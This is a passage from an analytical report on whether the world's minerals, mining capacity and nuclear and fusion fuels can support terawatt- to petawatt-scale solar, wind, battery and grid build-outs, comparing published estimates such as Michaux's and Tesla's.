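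| Material | Needed, 2025–2050 | Compared with yearly output | Compared with reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 145–280 million tonnes | peak of 30–65% of current mining | 16–32%* |
| Aluminium | 510–1,100 million tonnes | average of about 30–65% of current output* | no figure |
| Solar-grade silicon | 60–120 million tonnes | peak of one to two times current capacity | raw material is abundant |
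| Silver | 100,000–200,000 tonnes | peak slightly above solar's use in 2024 | 15–30% |
| Tin | 1–3 million tonnes | no figure | 30–64% |
| Indium | 60,000–160,000 tonnes | no figure | 120–320% of reserves and resources* |

*\* Author's calculations. The others are from the IEA PVPS study.*

Copper is the main concern for yearly supply. Cables account for 75% of solar's copper demand, and inverters, which convert a panel's direct current for the grid, account for 13%. This demand would peak in the mid-2040s at 7 to 15 million tonnes a year. If mines kept expanding at the 3% a year that Abdelbaky and colleagues cite, they would produce about 19 million tonnes more in 2045 than now, and solar's peak demand would equal roughly 40% to 80% of that increase (author's calculation). Vehicles, grids and buildings would compete for the rest. Earlier forecasts cited in the study already put the copper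 shortfall in 2035 at 10.5 to 11.5 million tonnes.

Aluminium demand is about as large relative to current production. About 70% would go into the structures that hold the solar panels. Aluminium ore is plentiful and, by Tesla's estimates, about 50% metal, compared with 1% for copper ore, so the difficulty is building smelters and supplying them with electricity. Silicon's raw material is also among the most common in the Earth's crust, but purifying it takes specialised factories. These can make about 3 million tonnes a year, and demand could reach 6 million by 2040. China already has more capacity than it needs and is adding more, so silicon supply is likely to be less of a problem than these figures suggest, according to the study.

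Tin is the main ingredient of the solder that joins solar cells together. In *Assessing tin demand and supply pressures under terawatt-scale photovoltaic deployment*, Chowdhury, Das and colleagues (2026) projected refined tin supply from past trends and found large, persistent shortfalls in several solar scenarios. More recycling and less tin per panel would narrow these shortfalls.

Indium is the only material in the table whose demand exceeds both reserves and resources. Some solar cell designs use it in a transparent layer that conducts electricity, and substitutes are still at an early stage of development. The best available estimate of reserves and resources is 50,000 tonnes and dates from 2009. Most silicon cells don't need indium, so the shortage limits particular designs more than solar power as a whole. Abdelbaky and colleagues conclude that cells using indium would have to stay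 well below 20% of the market once the industry makes terawatts of panels a year.

The study leaves out foundations, floating structures, control systems and battery storage, so a complete solar-powered energy system would need more material than the table shows. It also applies the same simplified, average list of cables and inverters to every solar installation. This is a significant weakness in the copper estimate, because nearly nine-tenths of the copper goes into those parts.

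### Silver and glass

Silver forms the fine lines that collect current on the front of a solar cell. *Technological learning for resource efficient terawatt scale photovoltaics* (Goldschmidt, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much silver the industry would need in two scenarios, in which solar capacity reaches 80 and 170 TWp by 2100. In 2018 a typical cell contained 100 milligrams of silver, or about 20 milligrams per watt (author's calculation). If silver per cell stayed constant, solar demand would exceed the world's mine output by 2027 in the fast scenario and 2051 in the slow one.

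Learning rates of 15% to 25% were applied to the silver in each cell. Silver demand stayed below 18,000 tonnes a year in the fast scenario with the lowest rate. In the slow scenario with the highest rate, it stayed near its 2018 level of about 2,000 tonnes a year.

Abdelbaky and colleagues estimate that panels shipped in 2024 used 8,600 tonnes of silver, more than four times the 2018 level. Silver per watt fell to about 14 milligrams, but production grew much faster. Their forecast averages only 3 to 4 milligrams per watt between now and 2050. At 14 milligrams, the 75 TWp case would need about a million tonnes of silver, one and a half times known reserves (author's calculations). The finding that silver reserves are sufficient therefore depends on manufacturers replacing most of the silver with copper.

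Sand is abundant, so only factory output limits the supply of glass. Goldschmidt and colleagues found that making panels with 2-millimetre glass on both sides would take more than the world's current float-glass production of 84 million tonnes a year by 2034 in the fast scenario and by 2074 in the slow one. Demand would reach that level when manufacturers make about 2 TWp of panels a year, three times 2025 installations (author's calculation). Forecasters now expect installations in 2030 to be no higher than in 2025, so 2034 looks too early.

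*Actions for sustainably scalable multi-terawatt photovoltaics* (Wagner, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a later review by several of the same researchers, puts the area of additional panels at around half a million square kilometres. Glass for both sides of those panels would take about 60 years to make at the current rate of float-glass production (author's calculation). The researchers favour multi-layer and thin-film cells to reduce the material and energy needed.

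### Wind turbines, vehicles and grids

In *Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials Under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios*, Wang, Hausfather and colleagues (2023) used published material intensities to estimate demand for 15 materials from 2020 to 2050 under 75 scenarios for limiting global warming. They covered every major kind of power station and concluded in their summary that reserves are sufficient. The figures in Ritchie (2023), *The world has enough minerals for low-carbon electricity*, support this for most materials, with cumulative demand below 15% of reserves. Tellurium is an exception, at 136%, but only certain thin-film solar panels need it, and silicon panels can replace them.

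Yearly output is again a tighter limit for some materials. Production of solar-grade silicon, tellurium and two rare-earth metals, neodymium and dysprosium, would have to more than double to meet demand. Many wind turbines use the rare earths in permanent magnets, but manufacturers can build turbines without such magnets, and Tesla assumes they will.

The results for bulk metals are now too optimistic for a world with a lot of solar power. The scenarios come from a database compiled for a 2018 climate report, and the material needed in each one rises directly with its wind and solar capacity. Peak aluminium demand was only 11% to 17% of yearly output, well below the average in the IEA PVPS study, even though the older inventory included every kind of power station.

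Wang and colleagues also left out electric vehicles. In Michaux's inventory, vehicles and their batteries need 138 million tonnes of copper, which is more than the power stations need. Solar panels need 48 million tonnes and wind turbines 43 million. Offshore turbines use nearly three times as much copper per unit of capacity as onshore ones (author's calculations from Michaux's figures).

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Material and Resource Requirements for the Energy Transition* (2023) covers the whole energy system. The commission, a coalition of energy companies, manufacturers, banks and environmental groups, expects the world to need more than 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by mid-century, an average of 11 TW. It also expects 1.5 billion electric cars with about 100 terawatt-hours of batteries, and up to 200 million kilometres of power lines, compared with 70 million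 today.

Demand on this scale could exceed current reserves of copper and nickel, but not total resources. The commission says that reserve expansion "can and will be achieved". Past experience makes this plausible, but it is a forecast about future exploration and prices, and the ore must also be mined in time. The commission expects that supplies of copper, nickel, lithium, cobalt, graphite and neodymium will be difficult to expand fast enough in the years to 2030.

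### Michaux's case for a shortage

Michaux, a mining specialist at the Geological Survey of Finland, estimated what it would take to replace fossil fuels, based on the work they did in 2018. He assumed that cars, vans and buses would run on batteries, and heavy trucks and diesel trains on hydrogen. He also included electric heating and steel made with hydrogen. He estimated that this system would need another 48,940 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about three-quarters of it from wind and solar. He then added up the metals needed for one generation of equipment, leaving out grids, later replacements and recycling.

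He calculated the total for four amounts of battery storage, each expressed as the length of time it could replace wind and solar power:

| Battery storage | Energy stored | Copper needed for the whole system | Copper compared with 2022 reserves | Share of copper in storage batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 TWh | 284 million tonnes | 0.3 times | 19% |
| 48 hours plus 10% | 226 TWh | 697 million tonnes | 0.8 times | 67% |
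| 28 days | 2,878 TWh | 6,165 million tonnes | 7 times | 96% |
| 12 weeks | 8,634 TWh | 18,033 million tonnes | 20 times | 99% |

*The last two columns are the author's calculations.*

The copper shortage therefore comes almost entirely from using batteries for long-term storage. Everything else in the system needs 231 million tonnes of copper, about a quarter of reserves. Michaux includes such large stores because wind and sunshine vary between seasons as well as between day and night. He thinks 12 weeks of storage is closest to the real need, though he also writes that "the true size of the needed buffer is unknown".

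The 12-week figure comes from a 2021 study of Germany by Oliver Ruhnau and Staffan Qvist, where it is the length of the period that determined how much storage the country needed. Wind and solar power still supplied much of the demand during those weeks, so the country needed to store far less than 12 weeks' worth of electricity. Their system stored most of it as hydrogen, which needs tanks or underground caverns instead of billions of tonnes of battery metals.

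Michaux rejects hydrogen because making it, compressing it and turning it back into electricity returns only 26% of the original energy. That loss is severe for daily use but more tolerable in a store used a few times a year. By his figures, filling a 28-day hydrogen store once would take about 20% of a year's electricity generation. Building a fifth more power stations would be expensive but would need far less copper than seven times the world's reserves.

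Assuming that battery designs stay fixed inflates the total further. Michaux assumes that storage batteries contain about 2.1 kilograms of copper per kilowatt-hour, eight to ten times the average in Tesla's plan. With Tesla's figure, a 28-day battery store would need 600 to 700 million tonnes of copper instead of 5,934 million (author's calculations). The whole system would then need roughly as much copper as the 2022 reserves, though a 12-week battery store would still need more than those reserves. The Breakthrough Institute's *Updated Mining Footprints and Raw Material Needs for Clean Energy* warns that commonly cited material figures often lag several years behind current designs.

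CleanTechnica's *No, Minerals Shortage Is Not A Decarbonization Problem* (2023) spends much of its criticism of Michaux on his lack of expertise in energy, which does not show that his numbers are wrong. *Wake up but for what* (2023), a blog post about his earlier work, is more useful. It traces the metal shortage to the four weeks of battery storage in his study, and points out that his estimate of the additional solar power needed rose by 497% between two versions of the study, while his estimate for nuclear power fell by 75%.

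The Geological Survey of Finland, Michaux's employer, draws a narrower conclusion than he does. In *There are bottlenecks in raw materials supply chain*, it says that batteries are not the solution for long-term storage and suggests converting surplus electricity into fuels or other products. Michaux's figures support that conclusion well, but they do not show that wind and solar power are unworkable as the main source of energy.

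The argument about recycling is sound, however. Even with six hours of storage, Michaux's system needs 31 million tonnes of lithium, about 25 times as much as the world mined from 1990 to 2023. Recycling can only recover lithium that has already been mined, so nearly all the lithium for the first generation of batteries must come from new mining.

### Tesla's opposite conclusion

Tesla's plan replaces fossil fuels with 30 terawatts of wind and solar capacity and 240 terawatt-hours of storage, about half of it in road vehicles. Tesla found no fundamental shortage of materials. The plan's stationary batteries would cover about six hours of average electricity use, which is close to Michaux's smallest storage case, so the disagreement between Tesla and Michaux is largely about seasonal storage.

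| | Michaux, six-hour case | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity a year | 58,000 TWh | 70,000 TWh |
| Stationary batteries | 26 TWh | 46 TWh |
| Vehicle batteries, including ships and aircraft for Tesla | 65 TWh | 152 TWh |
| Hydrogen storage | none | 642 TWh |
| Copper | 284 million tonnes | 164 million tonnes |

To size the system, Tesla modelled the United States hour by hour over four years of weather. The cheapest mix had more wind and solar capacity than the country needed on average, and 32% of its output went unused. The extra capacity reduced the need for storage, and hydrogen stored in underground caverns covered seasonal differences. Tesla then multiplied the American system by six to represent the world.

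That multiplication is the plan's weakest step, because other countries have different weather, demand and underground storage sites. The plan also replaces today's energy use without allowing for growth. Its copper total leaves out vehicle motors and wiring, and assumes that new power lines use aluminium. It allows about 4 milligrams of silver per watt of solar capacity, less than a third of the 2024 figure (author's calculation). Tesla compares the plan's material needs mainly with resources, which is an easier test than comparing them with reserves.

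The copper total would be about a fifth of 2022 reserves, so moderate errors in the estimate would not create a shortage of ore. Tesla sells batteries and electric cars, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Outside criticism has focused more on cost than on materials. Energy Central's *Tesla Master Plan Part 3 teardown* disputes the claim that the plan would cost less than continuing with fossil fuels, and InsideEVs' *Tesla's Master Plan Part 3 May Cost More Than Anticipated Per Benchmark* reports that the consultancy Benchmark considers the cost estimates too low.

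### What recycling and substitution can do

Recycling can supply only a small share of the materials while the system is growing quickly. Abdelbaky and colleagues estimate that retired solar panels could supply only 15% to 20% of the materials the industry needs between 2025 and 2050, even if recyclers collected every panel and recovered everything in it. More than 90% of the indium used in that period would still be in working panels in 2050.

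Recycling could supply a larger share of the demand for silver, 30% to 45%, because old panels contain much more silver per watt than new ones will. *Advances in Photovoltaic Module Recycling* (Wambach, Libby et al., 2026) reports that recyclers are recovering more material than before. Recycling will matter much more once growth slows and the number of panels being retired approaches the number being built.

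Substitution can help sooner because manufacturers can apply it to every new product, but it often shifts demand to another metal. Replacing copper cables with aluminium saves a scarcer metal. However, aluminium conducts only about 60% as well, so the cables must be thicker, and they need special connectors to prevent corrosion. Battery makers have more choice. Iron-phosphate batteries need no nickel or cobalt, and Michaux himself recommends developing sodium and zinc designs to reduce the need for lithium.

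People can also reduce mineral demand by changing what they build. *Beyond Extraction* (2026), a study by the Institute for Sustainable Futures for Greenpeace, examines ways to meet climate targets with fewer minerals. Down To Earth's *Urgent need to reduce mineral demand and prioritise sustainable alternatives* reports that the recommendations include public transport as well as recycling and new batteries. A bus can replace many cars and their batteries, which would save a good deal of copper if people chose to travel by bus.

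### How much mining it would replace

Our World in Data's *Low carbon technologies need far less mining* (2024) argues that the mining needed for clean energy should be compared with the mining that fossil fuels already require, not with no mining at all. People extract about 15 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas a year. Ritchie's *Mining quantities for low-carbon energy is hundreds to thousands of times lower* compares this with the 28 million tonnes of minerals that a fast transition might need in 2040, a ratio of more than 500 to one.

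That ratio is misleading because it compares finished minerals with raw fuel. Ritchie later estimated, in *The low-carbon energy transition will need less mining than fossil fuels*, that producing a kilogram of copper means mining 160 kilograms of ore and moving 510 kilograms of rock. In *Energy transition will require substantially less mining than the current fossil system*, Nijnens, Behrens and colleagues (2023) counted ore as well as metal. They found that solar panels and wind turbines require 9 to 13 kilograms of ore for each kilogram of minerals they contain, and electric-car batteries require 56.

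A clean energy system would require less mining overall than the fossil system it replaces. Leiden University's *Transition from fossil to clean energy will reduce global mining activities* (2023) reports that, in the scenario Nijnens and colleagues used, mining for transition minerals grows more than sixfold by 2040, but total mining falls as coal use declines. Tesla estimates that its system would need 3.3 billion tonnes of ore and other raw materials a year and reduce total extraction by 10.8 billion tonnes.

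Waste rock makes clean energy's advantage over fossil fuels less certain at the highest rates of construction. In the IEA PVPS study's highest case, producing 15 million tonnes of copper a year would require moving 7.7 billion tonnes of rock, about half the mass of fossil fuels extracted today (author's calculation from Ritchie's figure). But coal mines also move a great deal of rock. In the Australian records that Michaux cites, coal accounts for more than three-quarters of the 54 billion tonnes of waste from six kinds of mining since 1871.

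Creutzig, Simoes and colleagues, in *Demand-side strategies key for mitigating material impacts of energy transitions*, also expect less mining overall, and recommend reducing demand to limit the remaining damage. Clean energy compares more favourably once the system is in place, because a coal power station needs new fuel every day, while a solar panel can run for 25 years or more on the materials it started with. Wagner and colleagues estimate that a solar system needs 100 to 1,000 times less material over its lifetime than fossil-fuel generation.

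## Materials and fuel for five to five hundred times today's power

A petawatt of solar power would take about 20,000 million tonnes of copper with today's designs, roughly four times what geologists expect to find in all the world's copper deposits. A much thinner system, which has been proposed but not built, would take about 900 million tonnes, slightly less than current reserves. At 100 TW, today's nuclear reactors would use up the world's identified uranium in five months. Breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each tonne, could run on it for about 80 years.

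### Elements for a minimal solar system

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the 2026 essay series that also gives the land limit on solar power, includes a design for a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Its panels are plastic film containing perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and power lines carry the electricity up to 1,000 km. Each part only needs to last one year. The table lists the materials the system needs, in millions of tonnes.

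| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Need equals reserves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |
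| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 11 PW |
| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | 270 PW |

*The last column is the author's calculation.*

The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, and demand for each would exceed reserves before the system reached 100 TW. Other perovskite recipes should work without caesium. Iodine is harder to avoid, but Schnebele (2026), in *Iodine*, estimates that seawater contains about 90 billion tonnes of it.

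The series treats tin as the limit near 1 PW, and copper as a limit only once panels cover most of the land. The table only partly supports this. Demand for battery nickel exceeds reserves at about the same power as demand for tin does. Demand for copper exceeds reserves at 1.1 PW, when panels would cover less than a fifth of the land. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, lists 1,500 million tonnes of identified copper resources and another 3,500 million tonnes of undiscovered resources. Copper would last until panels covered most of the land only if miners found and extracted nearly all of it.

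These masses cover one year's equipment. After that, operators would have to recycle almost everything. At 1 PW, replacing a loss of 2.6% of the copper each year would take as much copper as the world now mines annually (author's calculation).

### Why the copper estimates differ 24-fold

| | Today's systems | Thin design |
|---|---|---|
| Copper per peak watt | 4.3 g | 0.095 g |
| Peak watts per average watt delivered | 5 | 9.3 |
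| Copper for 1 PW | 21,500 million tonnes | 884 million tonnes |
| Service life | 25 years | 1 year |
| Copper per average watt, per year of service | 0.86 g | 0.88 g |

*Author's calculations. Today's copper intensity is from Tesla's plan, and the IEA PVPS inventory implies a similar one. The last row assumes no recycling.*

Most of the saving comes from wiring, the main use of copper in today's solar systems. In the thin design, each hectare of panels has its own converter at the centre, so the current travels only 30 to 50 metres through copper. The converter raises the voltage, and aluminium lines at 500,000 volts carry the power the rest of the way. The converter's copper windings can be much smaller than an ordinary transformer's because it switches the current 2,000 times a second, and liquid cooling lets them carry more current.

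The short cables look physically reasonable, since they would lose only about 1% of the power passing through them at noon (author's estimate). Some of the gap may also come from overstating what today's systems need, because the published intensities are averages over very different installations. But the figure for today's systems leaves out batteries and long power lines, which the thin design includes.

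The last row of the table considerably weakens the comparison. A present-day system holds 24 times as much copper but lasts about 25 times as long, so without recycling both would consume copper at nearly the same rate. The thin design reduces the copper in use at any one time, which matters most to an economy growing very fast. A civilisation that had stopped growing at 1 PW would do better to combine its short cables with longer-lived parts.

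Nobody has built the complete system. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but the design needs about 25% from mass-produced film that survives a year outdoors. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The converters are closer to proven, because engineers have demonstrated similar devices. The most speculative parts each contribute little to the copper saving, so engineers could apply the wiring ideas to silicon panels even if the film failed.

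### Years of present production

Comparing the same needs with what mines and factories produce each year gives a different order of difficulty.

| Material | World output a year, million tonnes | Today's design: 100 TW | Today's design: 1 PW | Thin design: 100 TW | Thin design: 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1,900 | no figure | no figure | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| Aluminium | 70 | 110 years | 1,100 years | 5 years | 46 years |
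| Copper | 23 | 93 years | 930 years | 4 years | 38 years |
| Float glass | 84 | 270 years | 2,700 years | none needed | none needed |
| Iodine | 0.034 | none needed | none needed | 270 years | 2,700 years |

*Author's calculations, using round figures for steel and aluminium output. The iodine figure leaves out American production. The glass estimate assumes two 2-millimetre sheets per panel.*

Covering all the land with solar panels would generate about 6 PW and take six times as long as building enough panels for 1 PW. With today's designs, it would require 5,600 years of copper mining and 16,000 years of glassmaking at present rates.

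Glass would take the longest to supply for today's panels, and iodine would take the longest for the thin design. Steel would be the easiest, and less would be needed than the table shows because more than half of the iron would go into the batteries as ore. The plastic film and other carbon-based parts for 1 PW would contain about 3,700 million tonnes of carbon, a quarter of the mass of fossil fuels people extract in a year.

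If copper production grew by 3% a year and all of it went to solar construction, it could supply the thin design at 1 PW in 26 years, compared with 38 at constant production. Today's design would take about 113 years instead of 930, but by then mines would have to produce 28 times as much copper a year as they do now (author's calculations).

### Why reserves grow

The world can mine more of a mineral than its reported reserves without running out. In 1970, the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves stood at 980 million in 2024, according to USGS (2026). The agency describes reserves as a "working inventory". Drilling is expensive, so mining companies survey only as much ore as they will need. Higher prices make poorer rock worth mining and pay for more exploration.

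Lithium output and reserves can grow quickly. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, reports that mine output rose 31% in 2025, partly because prices had been high from 2021 to early 2023. Estimated reserves rose from 30 million tonnes to 37 million in a year.

Uranium resources have responded much less to higher prices. The uranium price rose sharply from mid-2021, but *Sufficient uranium resources exist*, from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that identified resources grew by less than 0.5% between the 2022 and 2024 editions of the agency's Red Book survey. They grew by 2.1% in the next edition, after a 46% rise in exploration, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). Exploration takes years to produce results, so more finds may follow.

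Estimates of the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered ones, rose from 1,600 million tonnes in 1970 to 5,000 million in the latest assessment. Building 1 PW with today's solar designs would require that total to more than quadruple. At that scale, the effects of mining poorer rock are a better guide to copper supply than the past growth in estimates.

### The energy cost of poorer ore

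A copper mine grinds its ore and separates out a concentrate, which a smelter turns into metal. Halving the ore's grade, the percentage of metal it contains, doubles the rock the mine must dig and grind for each tonne of copper:

mining energy per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / ore grade

Smelting takes about the same energy when the ore grade falls, because the concentrate has a standard composition. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites two studies whose results fall on either side of this rule. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole supply chain by about half. For mining and milling alone, Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found a steeper increase than the rule predicts, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

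Average copper grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. The thin design at 1 PW needs roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes. The series estimates that mining that much again would push the poorest ore in use to 0.37%, and mines would then need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Mining enough for the thin design at 6 PW would lower the grade to about 0.15% and require more than three times as much equipment per tonne. Today's design at 1 PW would take 27 times all the copper ever mined, far beyond the range of these estimates.

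At still lower grades, the energy needed to extract scarce metals may jump. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that some of a scarce metal forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can sort from the surrounding rock. The rest is scattered atom by atom through common silicate minerals, and extracting it would mean chemically breaking down the whole rock, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The grade below which this becomes necessary, called the "mineralogical barrier", is probably near 0.1% for copper.

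A petawatt civilisation might have enough energy to extract copper from ordinary rock. Producing a kilogram of copper now takes about 37 megajoules. If ordinary rock required 100 times as much, the copper for a thin 1 PW system would take about five weeks of the system's output. At 1,000 times, it would take a year, which is the system's whole life. The copper for today's heavier design would take 2.5 years of its output at the lower figure and 25 years, again its full service life, at the higher one (author's calculations). Copper from ordinary rock could therefore be anything from practical to useless for building power systems, and recycling would be essential if extraction took 1,000 times today's energy.

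Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium and manganese have no such barrier. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust by mass, and the richest iron ores are only about twice as rich as the poorest now in use. Producing these elements mainly requires energy and factories.

### Replacing the scarce elements

Aluminium is the most important substitute because it can replace copper in many uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than an equivalent copper one but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers are about 1.3 times larger with aluminium windings. A 1 PW system built to today's design would contain 21,500 million tonnes of copper, and replacing all of it would take about 11,000 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that aluminium would use about a week of the finished system's output (author's calculation).

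Ore is a bigger difficulty, because that much aluminium would require most or all of the world's known bauxite, the usual aluminium ore. The frames and mounts of today's panels would need about seven times as much aluminium again, though steel could replace it. Aluminium producers would eventually have to use clays and other common rocks, which is possible but costs more.

Nickel could come from the seabed. The thin design at 1 PW needs 259 million tonnes, and metal-rich nodules in the Pacific's Clarion–Clipperton Zone hold about 270 million. No company had mined such nodules commercially as of 2025.

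Iodine could come from seawater, but its concentration there is only 0.06 parts per million. Supplying the thin design at 1 PW would mean processing about 1.5 million cubic kilometres of seawater, or nearly 40 years' flow of all the world's rivers (author's calculation). Seaweed concentrates iodine, and Schnebele notes that certain species contain up to 0.45% when dry and were a major source until 1959. Even so, the system would need about 20 billion tonnes of dried seaweed (author's calculation). Designing a panel without iodine looks much easier, and silicon panels already use none.

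### Is scarcity only a matter of cost?

Many economists think markets can overcome material shortages. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more, use less, recycle or switch to something else. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals, including copper, tin and nickel, would be cheaper in real terms ten years later, and he won on all five. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a similar argument about a fully automated economy. In its model, a tenfold rise in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the maximum growth rate by only about 2%, because mining these metals is a small part of industry.

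Ecological economists, such as Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, reply that prices are a poor guide to physical limits. A mine can work poor ore cheaply while energy is cheap. Neither the market price of copper nor a ten-year bet reflects the damage from waste rock or the needs of later generations. Substituting one material for another also takes energy. Georgescu-Roegen added that materials disperse as people use them, so no economy can recycle everything.

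The energy objection is strong for a world short of power but weaker for one with fifty times today's supply, as the aluminium example shows. Dispersal is a serious problem for a system that must recycle all its parts every year. Waste is the hardest objection to answer by adding power. At Ritchie's figure of 510 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of copper, building 1 PW of today's solar systems would require moving 11 trillion tonnes of rock, the mass of 730 years of fossil-fuel extraction at today's rate. The thin design would require moving about 450 billion tonnes, or 30 years' worth (author's calculations). Falling ore grades would raise both figures.

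The economists' case is convincing for 100 TW if designs change, since builders would have decades to find substitutes. At 1 PW and above, it depends on particular substitutes working at a scale nobody has tested. Modelling a tenfold increase in the price of copper ore also requires assuming that enough ore exists at that price.

### Uranium and thorium

Today's 418 reactors need about 64,500 tonnes of uranium a year (Campbell, 2026, *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*). The latest Red Book lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium recoverable for less than 260 dollars a kilogram. That would supply the present fleet for about 125 years and, according to the Red Book, is enough to meet even the highest demand projected to 2050.

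Generating 100 TW of electricity with reactors would require about 20 million tonnes of uranium a year, more than 300 times what mines produced in 2024.

| Fuel | Amount, million tonnes | 100 TW | 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified uranium, today's reactors | 8.1 | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| Uranium in seawater, today's reactors | 4,500 | 225 years | 22 years |
| Identified uranium, breeders | 8.1 | 80 years | 8 years |
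| Uranium in seawater, breeders | 4,500 | 45,000 years | 4,500 years |
| Known thorium resources, breeders | 6 | 60 years | 6 years |
| Lithium reserves, fusion | 37 | 110 years | 11 years |
| Lithium resources, fusion | 150 | 450 years | 45 years |
| Lithium in seawater, fusion | about 240,000 | 700,000 years | 70,000 years |

*Author's calculations for electricity. Breeder and fusion figures assume 40% efficiency and no wasted fuel. Seawater and thorium amounts are commonly cited estimates.*

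Seawater holds far more uranium than known ores, but at a concentration of only about 3 milligrams per tonne. Japanese researchers collected roughly a kilogram of uranium compound from seawater in trials around 2000, but nobody does this commercially. Producing 100 TW with today's types of reactor would require extracting all the uranium from about 6 million cubic kilometres of seawater every year, about six times the annual flow of the Gulf Stream off Florida (author's calculation).

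Breeder reactors need up to about 200 times less uranium than ordinary reactors. Ordinary reactors mostly split uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Breeders turn the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium and split that. Only a handful have operated at commercial size, and France closed its largest, Superphénix, in the late 1990s after technical and political problems.

Each gigawatt of breeder capacity also needs roughly five tonnes of plutonium or uranium-235 to start. All the uranium-235 in the world's identified resources would start about 11 TW of breeders (author's calculation). Reaching 100 TW from there would take a little over three doublings. Each doubling would probably take a decade or more, because existing reactors would first have to breed enough spare fuel.

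Thorium is three or four times as common as uranium in the Earth's crust, but it also needs breeding, because a reactor must first convert it into uranium-233. Its known resources would last about as long as identified uranium. Together, the uranium and thorium in a tonne of average rock could release about 40 times as much energy as a tonne of coal. Running 1 PW of breeders on ordinary rock would require processing almost 80 billion tonnes a year, about five times the mass of fossil fuels people now extract (author's calculations). With working breeders, heat would limit nuclear power before fuel did. Reactors supplying 1 PW of electricity at 33% efficiency would release 3 PW of heat, enough to warm the planet by about 1.8 °C if the greenhouse effect stayed fixed, and by roughly 3 to 5 °C with feedbacks such as extra water vapour (author's calculations).

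### Fuel for fusion

The easiest fusion reaction to start joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Seawater holds enough deuterium to supply 100 TW for billions of years. Tritium decays too quickly to accumulate in nature, so a fusion plant would have to make its own by surrounding the reaction with lithium. The lithium figures in the table count only lithium-6, the form best suited to making tritium, which is about 7.6% of natural lithium.

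A 100 TW fusion fleet would need the lithium-6 from about 330,000 tonnes of lithium a year, slightly more than the 290,000 tonnes mined in 2025 (author's calculation). The remaining 92% of the lithium would work just as well in batteries.

No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid, and nobody has run a fusion reactor that makes all the tritium it uses. A one-gigawatt plant would burn roughly 140 kilograms of tritium a year, several times the world's civilian stock, so the first plants would have to breed their own fuel and the starting supply for later ones.

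## How long mines, factories and grids take to build

A copper mine opens about 17 years after geologists discover the deposit, although building it takes only a few of those years. A major power line takes about eight years in Europe and the United States, but 18 months in China. Most of the difference comes from permits, finance and queues. Planners can allow for such delays in an economy growing at 2% a year, but in an industry that doubles every year, a two-year delay cuts output on any given date by three-quarters.

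### Mines

Copper mines take an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to the data company S&P Global (2026). *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) found an average of 16 years for 232 mines of all kinds. The 203 that had opened took an average of 14 years, while the 29 that had completed feasibility studies but not yet opened are on course to average nearly 30.

Most of the time it takes to open a mine is spent finding out what is underground. In a sample of 127 mines, Manalo (2023) found that exploration and studies took 12.4 years for copper, of a total of roughly 14 to 16 years. That leaves two to four years for raising money, getting the last permits and building the mine (author's calculation). Total times in the sample ranged from six to 32 years. Exploration is getting harder. Copper companies now drill to an average depth of about 600 metres, nearly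 50% deeper than in 2010.

Financing can delay a mine for years even after its feasibility studies are finished. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine completed its feasibility study in 2011 but opened only in 2018, partly because its owners had trouble raising funds. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines began production 12 years after its studies ended.

Mine permits take seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Australia and Canada, according to Manalo's 2023 article. The Resolution copper project in Arizona may open in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies have paused and withdrawn permits. The project cleared its biggest federal hurdle in March 2026 but still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste.

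Estimates of how long a mine takes to open in the United States vary widely because researchers count different mines. The 2023 study gives 13 years, based on only three mines that had opened. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, gives 19.1 years. S&P Global (2024) gives almost 29 years because it includes projects that have not opened and assumes opening dates for them. Counting only finished mines avoids these assumptions but leaves out the slowest projects.

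The 2025 article also reports that recent mines took nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. Much of that increase probably comes from the choice of sample. The 2026 update covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. Manalo (2024) makes a fairer comparison, which still shows a substantial slowdown, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23.

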